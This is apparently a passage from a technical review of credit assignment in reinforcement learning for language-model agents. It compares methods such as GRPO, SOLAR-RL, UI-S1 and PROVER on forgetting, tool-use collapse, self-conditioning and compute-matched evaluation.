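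GRPO's reward for Finished, the action that declares a task complete, also dropped late in training, while SOLAR-RL's did not. On Launch, Scroll, Wait and Type, SOLAR-RL was mainly steadier. On Click, it did about as well as GRPO or slightly better. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small gain on Click to the denser supervision clicks already have, and take the overall pattern as a sign that SOLAR-RL improves credit assignment over long tasks. More frequent feedback alone would explain the pattern equally well.

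The SOLAR-RL paper also measured the success rate of single actions within longer tasks. On harder instructions, GRPO levelled off at 66–67% for tasks of 6 to 13 steps, while SOLAR-RL reached about 70%. For tasks of 14 steps or more, GRPO stayed around 58–60% and SOLAR-RL peaked at about 66%. When both methods skipped the first stage, GRPO stopped improving after about 200 training steps on the longest tasks with simple instructions, while SOLAR-RL continued to improve. If mistakes were independent, an agent that got 66% of actions right would complete about 0.3% of 14-step tasks.

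The experiments lack an agent trained on step rewards alone. GRPO received one sparse score per attempt and SOLAR-RL received a reward at every step, so the curves compare dense rewards with sparse ones. A plain reward for matching the expert at each step might have prevented the collapse just as well. This is more likely because SOLAR-RL's candidates are independent.

### Training on complete tasks

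UI-S1 comes closer to a fair test, because Lu and colleagues trained several agents on the same recordings, all starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One agent imitated the expert, and another used GRPO on one step at a time, with the expert's earlier actions as its history. The semi-online agents worked through each recording with their own output in their history and received credit for later steps.

| Training | Android Control, single steps | GUI Odyssey, single steps | Recorded tasks completed | AndroidWorld, live tasks |
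|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 52.4 | 9.1 | 14.9 |
| Imitation | 56.1 | 43.2 | 9.3 | 21.7 |
| Step-by-step GRPO | 59.0 | 48.7 | 10.5 | 15.7 |
| Semi-online | 66.8 | 56.3 | 16.0 | 30.4 |
| Imitation, then semi-online (UI-S1) | 68.2 | 59.5 | 16.3 | 34.0 |

Step-by-step GRPO raised single-step accuracy on Android Control by 6.3 points but AndroidWorld success by only 0.8 points, which is one task out of 116. Semi-online training raised the same two measures by 14.1 and 15.5 points, respectively. It also improved accuracy on GUI Odyssey, which was not in the training data, while imitation and step-by-step GRPO both lowered it. In this comparison, training on complete tasks improved single-step skills more than training on single steps did. However, the semi-online agent's accuracy in locating the right element on Android Control fell slightly, from 72.5% to 71.3%. Step-by-step GRPO lowered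 it further, to 68.2%.

The agents also differed on a task that involved copying a transaction from a receipt. The step-by-step agent planned to open the next app but then ended the attempt. The imitation agent lost the details of the receipt and tried to create a file that already existed. UI-S1 completed the task but failed another because of a weak single-step skill. It correctly remembered five numbers from a web page but multiplied them incorrectly.

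Semi-online training differs from the step-by-step baseline in both its history and its reward. An ablation separates the two by setting the discount on later rewards to 0, which keeps the agent's own output in its history but removes later steps from its step-level credit. Agents trained this way completed 10.2% to 12.5% of recorded tasks, about the same as the step-by-step baseline. Restoring the discount to 0.5 raised completion by 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points across all nine pairs of settings. Most of the gain on complete tasks therefore seems to come from the reward, though these runs lasted only one pass through the data. Lu and colleagues don't report single-step accuracy for these runs, so the ablation doesn't directly show whether agents kept their single-step skills.

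They also didn't train their own online agent. Instead, they compared the semi-online agent with MobileGUI-7B, another team's online agent, which completed 30.0% of AndroidWorld tasks. The semi-online agent did no worse, at 30.4%, but the two agents differ in training data as well as method.

### Skills needed late in a task

An agent that often fails early gets little practice at the later steps, and may forget how to do them. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* with a simulated robot that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. The robot had already learned the last two tasks, but forgot them while it practised the first two. It relearned them slowly once it reached them again, and in the end did no better than a robot trained from scratch.

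The same thing happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that had learned to play from Room 7 onwards got steadily worse at that room while learning to reach it from the start of the game. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when it entered the room again, but never regained its original success rate. In the dungeon game NetHack, the starting agent imitated an expert program but rarely got past the first level, and further training made it worse.

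Simple methods prevented much of the loss. For the robot, the most effective one stored situations from earlier training and penalized the agent for acting differently in them, which let it complete all four tasks 80% of the time. Another method penalized drift from the original agent only in situations that the current agent met. This raised the NetHack score from about 5,000 to over 10,000 points, but it failed in the robot tasks, where the agent had to change its early behaviour and wasn't reaching the later stages. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model has the same limitation because it also applies only to the agent's own attempts.

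The problem could affect SOLAR-RL, which discards everything after the first invalid step. If 90% of actions are valid, only about a quarter of its attempts reach the fourteenth step. UI-S1's patches keep later steps in training, which seems to help. With 1,000 training samples, AndroidWorld success rose from 30.0% without patches to 34.0% with one patch per attempt. Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice on later steps. Wołczyk and colleagues didn't test models with more than a billion parameters, so it remains unclear how severe this forgetting is in language-model agents.

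### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

Large models seem to keep unrelated skills fairly well under reinforcement learning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They tested the language model on skills outside its training, such as general knowledge and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. With GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward, these old skills hardly changed. When supervised training on example answers reached similar results on the new task, the models lost much more of their old skills.

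The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting behaviour on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measure this distance as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the new task, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

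Reinforcement learning tends to keep this distance small because it learns from the model's own outputs. Suppose an agent opens a settings page through the menu 60% of the time, through the search bar 20% of the time, and otherwise fails. Rewarding success makes both working routes more likely. Training the agent to imitate an expert who always uses the search bar makes it use the menu less, even though the menu worked just as well. In the image experiment, supervised training on answers chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

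*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage mainly to training on the model's own outputs, not to how the method estimates advantages or penalizes drift. If so, credit assignment may have little effect on whether an agent keeps its old skills, because step-by-step and whole-attempt training can both use the agent's own actions. The order of UI-S1's results on GUI Odyssey fits this account. Imitation lost the most accuracy, step-by-step GRPO lost less, and semi-online training, where the agent also produces its own history, gained accuracy.

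Shenfeld and colleagues' findings don't rule out the skill losses that Wołczyk and colleagues saw. The small networks in Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments had to learn early stages they couldn't do at all, which probably moved them much further from their starting behaviour.

### Agents that stop using tools

Calling a tool is a single-step skill that whole-attempt credit can discourage. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) attributes this to agents retrying when something goes wrong, which often leaves failed attempts with more tool use. Suppose two successful attempts each use 50 tokens for tool calls, and two failed attempts each use 150. If every token receives its attempt's score, +1 for success and −1 for failure, the tool tokens receive a total credit of $100 - 300 = -200$. Even a retry that works gets negative credit if the attempt later fails.

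This needn't teach the agent to avoid tools if the results are averaged over enough attempts. Once an attempt has gone wrong, whatever the agent does next gets a low score, and a penalty that applies equally to every action in a state doesn't favour any of them. But groups of attempts are small, and the paper finds that averaging the loss over tokens amplifies the imbalance by giving longer attempts more weight. The paper's method adjusts the credit for tool calls and for the decision to use a tool, and replays earlier examples. Agents trained this way kept using tools and performed better.

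The decline can be very fast. *ParaVT* (2026) trained agents to answer questions about videos, and under GRPO the average number of tool calls fell from 2.5 to 0 within seven training steps. A penalty for skipping tools prevented this, but the agents often formatted their calls badly. The starting model also affected tool use. Under the paper's full method, an agent based on Qwen3-VL still called a tool in 14.4% of attempts, while one based on Qwen2.5-VL made no calls in 520 steps.

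*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) compared whole-attempt and turn-level credit in agents that search once and then answer. With turn-level credit, the agent's searches eventually ran successfully every time, and its answers were more accurate. The steadier tool use is expected, because the turn-level method also rewards successful searches directly. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes collapse to a different mechanism. In its experiments, training over-amplified the tokens that mark the structure of a tool call, and alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training kept the agent more stable.

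Rewards for the final result don't always suppress tool use. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), training with these rewards raised the number of working tool calls on arithmetic puzzles from below one to about one per attempt, and accuracy improved. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained models that could zoom in on part of an image. With a reward only for correct answers, the models kept making useful calls and made fewer harmful ones. Adding 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that used the tool made the models call it much more often, including on questions they could answer without it.

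An agent that stops calling a tool may have learned that it doesn't need the tool, or may have forgotten how to use it. Researchers could tell which by instructing the trained agent to call the tool and checking whether the call still works. A skill the agent can still use when instructed is easier to restore than one it has lost.

### What the agent sees of its past

Better use of history can improve single-step accuracy without any change in the reward. Before training HiconAgent, Zhou and colleagues gave the base model zero, one or two earlier steps and sampled eight answers for each. The best amount of history differed from step to step, and a shorter history sometimes earned a clearly higher reward. They therefore varied the length during training, drawing $\tau$ earlier steps with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\tau}$. They raised $\lambda$ from about 0, so longer histories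 gradually became more likely.

HiconAgent also saves computation by removing old screenshots after the model's sixth layer while keeping the record of past actions. In a test, removing past actions in the early layers hurt accuracy much more than removing past screenshots, but past actions alone were of limited use. The model seems to combine each action with its screenshot in the early layers and use the result in later layers. The table shows single-step accuracy as the team added each part of the method to a 3-billion-parameter model.

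| Training | Android Control | AITW | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with old screenshots removed | 44.9 | 45.6 | 43.2 |
| Also trained with the full history | 48.7 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| Also matched to the full-history predictions | 51.0 | 50.8 | 48.7 |
| Also with varying history length | 52.4 | 51.9 | 50.1 |

Varying the length helped only with the right schedule. Choosing lengths uniformly lowered Android Control accuracy from 51.0% to 50.5%. The full method improved most on the action that declares a task finished. SOLAR-RL claims that its reward gives it an advantage on this action, among others. HiconAgent's reward covers only the current step, so an agent can get better at recognizing the end of a task without credit based on the whole attempt.

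In *GUI-Rise*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace old screenshots with a short written summary that the agent updates at every step. They reward each summary for how well it supports later actions. This is a small form of credit assignment because it rewards the agent for recording details before it needs them.

### Learning from one's own mistakes, in the wrong sense

A longer history can also contain more of the agent's mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. Each turn, it gets one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. Almost all the models they tried got the first turn right nearly every time. But without step-by-step reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

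To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate when the earlier answers were correct, but still got worse when those answers contained errors.

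This effect, in which an agent's mistakes make later mistakes more likely, is called self-conditioning. It can't reduce the chance of a flawless attempt, because it starts only after the first mistake, but it does reduce the chance of recovery. Suppose an agent is 99% accurate until its first mistake and 90% accurate afterwards. Over 50 steps, it has a 61% chance of making no mistakes, the same as if it stayed 99% accurate throughout, but its average number of mistakes rises from 0.5 to 1.4. UI-S1's test on recorded tasks stops at the first mismatch, so it can't detect self-conditioning. Neither SOLAR-RL nor UI-S1 leaves wrong actions in the history, so neither prepares an agent for self-conditioning.

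Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern, or that the models may work out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in their context. Removing old turns also helped models that don't reason, but this works only when the agent no longer needs the information in them. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results.

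Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic tasks. Using written notes on failed attempts, Sinha and colleagues estimate that something similar occurred in 48% of failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. They acknowledge that judging which steps were wrong is subjective in these tasks, and an agent may repeat a mistake only because it never knew what to do.

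Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one event mechanically causes the next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it ran in the Codex command-line tool, so the software around a model also matters. Since scores would fall with length even at constant accuracy per step, these results don't show whether the newest models still self-condition. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) examines this question in the same Qwen3 models and scores the parts of a long task separately. A counter that the model wrote out explicitly stayed accurate, which supports keeping important information in writing.

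### An experiment that would separate the three questions

A phone emulator that can restore saved states would make a direct test possible. Researchers could take one agent after single-action training and continue training it in eight ways, covering every combination of three choices:

- **Reward:** a score for the current step alone, or one that also depends on how the attempt ends.
- **Practice:** single steps from saved states, or complete tasks from the beginning.
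- **History:** the current screen only, or the agent's earlier steps as well.

Both rewards would need to arrive at every step and have the same average size and spread. SOLAR-RL's comparison with GRPO did not ensure this. For single-step practice, a frozen copy of the agent could finish each attempt to supply the final result. All eight agents would need the same computing budget. A ninth agent could receive final results shuffled between attempts, to check that any benefit comes from the information in the results.

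Researchers would measure accuracy for each type of action before and after training, scoring early and late steps separately. They would repeat the test with a few mistakes planted in the history, and also run the agents on complete live tasks. Detecting a change as small as SOLAR-RL's 1.4-point drop in choosing the right type of action would take about 2,300 test steps per agent, if the gap must be twice its standard error. By the same standard, detecting a 5-point difference in live success, at rates near one third, would take about 700 attempts per agent, or six passes through AndroidWorld. Repeating the training runs would increase both numbers.

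If agents trained with step-only rewards kept their skills equally well, SOLAR-RL's stability would come from frequent feedback rather than from using information about the whole attempt. If agents trained on complete tasks lost accuracy only on late steps, the cause would be the forgetting that Wołczyk and colleagues describe, and more practice on those steps would help more than a new reward.

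## Whether finer credit is worth its cost

Assigning finer credit takes computation that GRPO could use for more attempts or updates. Most comparisons so far gave each method the same number of updates, which ignores the extra computation. This matters little for methods such as GiGPO, which only regroup attempts the agent has already made, but a great deal for methods that rerun the task.

### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

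In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared training methods using equal compute. Their 1,668 runs trained six language models with up to 4 billion parameters to solve maths problems with numeric answers. The main dense-reward method, which is similar to VinePPO, cuts each solution at five points and has the model write four new endings from each point. It then adds the change in estimated value across each segment to the GRPO score of that segment's tokens.

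The endings made up 91% of the text generated in training. If the cuts are evenly spaced, an ending is on average half as long as a solution, so the twenty endings generated for each solution contain as much text as ten solutions, or ten elevenths of the total. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model received 584 updates under ordinary GRPO but only 50 with the dense reward.

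After the same number of updates, the dense reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of GRPO. With the same number of tokens it was 14.3 points behind, and with the same training time, 7.8 points behind. The gap is smaller when measured by time because the model generates endings in large, efficient batches and never trains on them. Updates took 61% of GRPO's training time, so GRPO took three times as long to use the same number of tokens.

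The table shows how versions that use less compute compared with GRPO, in percentage points. The figures for fresh endings come from 12 new pairs of runs, and the critic's come from 24.

| Source of the step credit | At equal tokens | At equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four endings per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two endings per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One ending per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in predicted value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
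| Critic, result minus predicted value | +0.7 | −0.7 |

Extra endings improved accuracy only slightly, because randomness in the endings accounted for only 4% of the mean squared size of the update. The critic, a simple regression on the model's internal activations, uses no endings, but fitting it increased training time by almost a quarter.

These comparisons stopped when the faster method had used up its tokens, so Singh and colleagues also tested four versions with longer solutions, giving each as much training time as GRPO needed. None beat GRPO. The version with four endings per cut finished 3.3 points behind, and one that also trained on its endings finished 5.2 points behind because the extra training slowed each update. The version with one ending per cut and a version closer to VinePPO each finished 1.1 points behind, though the gap for one ending per cut could be chance.

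### Why the gradient test misled

A gradient test can check a reward before training, with little compute. It computes the update the reward would produce on a fixed batch and compares its direction with a reference direction, estimated from separate samples, that would raise expected accuracy. Singh and colleagues examined only the part of the update that GRPO couldn't produce by reweighting whole solutions. For the dense reward, this part had a cosine of 0.84 with the reference direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Shuffling the credit within each solution reduced the cosine to about 0, so the reward had evidently credited useful segments.

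Accuracy can fall even when the direction is good. In separate runs with a learning rate ten times as high, adding the dense reward at a low weight changed accuracy by less than 3 points, while a high weight lowered it by 12.4 points. In the high-weight runs, the cosine stayed above 0.96 even as accuracy fell from 25% to 12%.

Updates that are too large can have this effect. Suppose accuracy is highest at $x = 0$ and the model starts at $x = 1$. If its updates take it to −2, then 4, then −8, each one points towards the peak but overshoots it, leaving the model further away than before. The high-weight models did drift about 30 times as far from their starting behaviour as the low-weight ones, measured by KL divergence. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training over-optimized the reward.

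A second test also accounts for noise. For an update $u$ and an estimated accuracy gradient $\hat h$, it calculates

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\langle u,\hat h\rangle\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u\rVert^2},$$

which is proportional to the best improvement that one small step could bring. By this measure, the dense reward was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. Counting tokens therefore put the rewards based on fresh endings in the right order. It still overestimated the accuracy reached with all five rewards in the table, by 0.8 to 1.8 points, which is as large as the gains that researchers would hope to detect. The test describes a single step of ideal size from the starting model, whereas training takes many steps of a preset size while the model changes.

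### Other uses of the same budget

GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results, so Singh and colleagues also tried using a little computation to choose problems. Before each update, a critic predicted the model's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems, and the model trained mostly on those closest to 50%. At equal tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 0.8 points for the Qwen2.5 model. The other four models showed no clear gain on the same problems. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of these results, so a poorly tuned baseline could make an ineffective method look useful.

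Results from short maths answers may not carry over to agents. In the main runs, solutions could have at most 380 tokens, and 73% of the untrained model's attempts hit that limit, so every method partly taught the model to finish within the limit. The equal-budget tests of dense rewards used only Qwen models. The version closest to VinePPO was an adaptation. The original samples nine endings at every reasoning step and uses a different training recipe, and its developers reported reaching PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

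### Rerunning only the turns that may matter

PROVER, the method of *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, uses far fewer reruns. It considers groups of eight attempts in which one, two or three succeeded. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compares the shortest success with the failures and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. PROVER restores the environment to its state just before those turns and runs the current agent to the end eight times, then does the same from just after them. The difference in success rate estimates the advantage of the whole segment:

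$$\widehat\Delta = \widehat V_{\text{after}} - \widehat V_{\text{before}}.$$

PROVER adds the estimate to the GRPO score of the segment's tokens only if the estimate is positive. It uses at most 16 reruns per group of eight attempts, whereas Singh and colleagues' main reward used 20 endings for every solution.

The team, based at Microsoft and three universities, compared PROVER with ordinary GRPO and with a version of GRPO that used groups of 9 to 12 attempts instead of 8, so that its total number of runs was about the same as PROVER's. The table gives success rates for Qwen3.5 models, or accuracy for search questions, in per cent. SPO-chain divides every successful attempt in the same kinds of group into thirds and reruns from the points between them.

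| Method | ALFWorld, 2B | WebShop, 2B | Search, 2B | ALFWorld, 4B | WebShop, 4B | Search, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.1 | 42.5 | 35.6 | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 |
| GRPO, matched number of runs | 84.1 | 39.0 | 37.8 | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 |
| GiGPO | 85.8 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 97.0 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| SPO-chain | 75.9 | 47.8 | 27.7 | 94.3 | 47.5 | 39.9 |
| PROVER, random segment | – | – | – | 94.0 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
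| PROVER | 90.8 | 47.7 | 39.8 | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

PROVER beat the matched version of GRPO in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.8 points with the smaller model and 4.6 with the larger one. Choosing the segment at random removed the benefit, with the 4B agent averaging 59.7% over the three tasks, compared with 60.1% for ordinary GRPO and 64.4% for PROVER. The judge also seems to find turns that matter, since reruns on search questions gave a positive estimate for 62.5% of its choices but only 19.5% of random ones.

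Each figure averages three evaluations rather than three training runs, so we don't know how much the results would vary if the team retrained the agents. Giving GRPO more attempts lowered the 2B model's WebShop score by 3.5 points, which suggests that differences of a few points can arise by chance.

The comparison also matches only the number of runs. Every method made 100 updates, but in Singh and colleagues' study, GRPO came out ahead because it made extra updates. With the 4B model on ALFWorld, GRPO could have used PROVER's extra runs to make only about 9 more updates, so the equal number of updates probably matters little there. On search questions, however, PROVER took 2.25 minutes per update and GRPO took 1.39, so GRPO could have made about 160 updates in the same time. The judge also costs 4 to 11 cents per update.

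The size of PROVER's bonus is less reliable than the choice of segment. With eight reruns on each side, the estimate has a standard error of up to 0.25, so only a very large effect can be clearly distinguished from noise. Keeping only positive estimates also biases the bonus upward, as the team acknowledges. If a segment makes no difference and the agent succeeds half the time, the estimate is still positive in about 40% of cases, and the average bonus is about 0.10.

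### How length changes the comparison

Zhang conjectures that as tasks get longer, more of a fixed budget should go to finer credit and less to extra attempts. If only two or three turns in a hundred determined the result, finding them could be worth more than a few more attempts.

But rerunning from every turn also takes more compute on longer tasks. In the earlier example of a 50-turn attempt, eight reruns from every turn take about as much compute as 200 full attempts, while eight from each end of one short segment in the middle would take only about as much as eight. Finer credit is therefore more likely to be worth the compute on long tasks if the method tests only a few turns or gets its credit from attempts it already has. CARL, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, takes a related approach by training only on the actions where the agent was most uncertain. It matched the performance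 of a version trained on all actions, with 72% fewer gradient updates.

Reruns also take time that token counts don't include. Zhang notes that resetting a container, browser or code repository can take seconds to minutes.

PROVER's results are encouraging but don't settle the conjecture, because it was tested only on shorter tasks. Its agents had at most 50 turns on ALFWorld, 30 on search questions and 15 on WebShop, while agents that repair software or operate a desktop may need 100.

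### How much a final result can teach

Early evidence favoured feedback on steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared models trained to judge maths solutions using either labels for each step or a single label for the outcome. The models trained on step labels did significantly better at every amount of data. Both kinds of model were trained on the same solutions, but the comparison did not equalize the cost of labelling.

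Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, investigated whether outcome labels are inherently less useful for learning a policy. Their main theorem covers learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each labelled with the sum of its step rewards. A learner can fit a step reward function whose sums match these labels, then use it as if it had observed every step. For a policy $\pi$, the error in the estimated return is at most a constant times

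$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the recorded policy did. Outcome labels are therefore no harder to learn from than step labels, up to a factor that grows as a power of $H$.

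This is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel within each recorded attempt but not in a new one. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same states. If the errors before such a state varied between attempts, no continuation from that state could make the fitted sums match all the totals. The theorem also assumes that the true step rewards are among the candidates and that the recorded policy covers what the new policy will do.

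Coverage is a hard condition to meet for language agents. Suppose the recorded agent chose at random between two buttons at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always presses the left one. If the state is only the current page and doesn't depend on earlier choices, $C = 2$. If the state includes the full history, only one in $2^{20}$ recorded attempts reached the new policy's final state, so $C$ is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this happens when the state contains all the text so far, as it does for language models.

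In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove that with outcome labels the number of attempts needed can grow as $H^4$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task. The known lower bound for step labels is $H^3$. If step labels attain that bound, the extra factor of $H$ means outcome labels could need about 50 times as many attempts on a 50-step task, ignoring constants.

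Outcome labels do far worse when the result isn't a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie study tasks where a single wrong step ruins the attempt and the only label is the final result. Even with good coverage of individual actions, the number of recorded attempts needed can grow as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. If each of 20 steps has one right and one wrong option, about one random attempt in a million succeeds, whereas labels on each step would soon show which options are right. An agent that is 95% accurate per step would succeed in about 36% of its attempts, so this worst case applies more to learning from nearly random behaviour than to fine-tuning a capable agent.

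Results are also mixed when the learner collects its own attempts. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under related conditions. They also construct a two-step problem where learning from outcomes requires a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of reward features, although feedback on each step makes the problem easy.

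None of these theorems directly settles whether agents should receive process rewards. The step labels in Jia and colleagues' theorem are the task's own immediate rewards. In a task with only a final pass or fail, those rewards are 0 until the end, so they add no information beyond the outcome. A label would be more informative if it showed whether a step made success more likely. Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage under any fixed policy can serve as a step reward without changing the best policy, while using action values instead can change it.

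A model can also learn something about individual steps from outcomes alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge attempts, rewarding only their final verdicts, and tested whether they could find the first mistake. On agent tasks, their accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points. The gains were smaller and less consistent than in maths, because an agent can fail by missing an action or having too little evidence, without taking any clearly wrong step.

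### What published comparisons leave out

Zhang checked how 42 papers on credit assignment for language models reported their experiments. The sample isn't random, so reporting in the wider literature may differ.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a method that scores whole attempts | 40 |
| A test that isolates the effect of the credit method | 39 |
| Full matching of model, data and budget | 19 |
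| Partial matching | 21 |
| Extra cost of the credit method as a direct figure | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| Repeated evaluation only | 7 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly all the papers compare their idea with an alternative, but fewer than half fully match the budgets. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents, mixed settings or teams of models repeat their training runs. Singh and colleagues used up to 60 pairs of runs to measure gains of about a point, which a single run can't reliably show.

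Finer credit can also require computation that a comparison of final training runs would leave out. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write software tests that reveal bugs. It produced a correct, bug-revealing test in 28.8% of tasks on one benchmark, compared with 25.9% for the best earlier method. Training the model that scores each reasoning step required a 32-billion-parameter model to write eight continuations from every step and another large model to check the resulting labels. The method also learns from some failed attempts by self-distillation, so the gain can't be attributed to the step scores alone.

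Zhang declines to rank methods across papers because the papers differ in their base models, data, budgets, task versions and checkers. A fair ranking would change only the credit method. Differences in the base model alone can outweigh the gains under study. For example, ordinary GRPO reached 93.8% on ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-4B, while GiGPO reached 90.8% with the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B.
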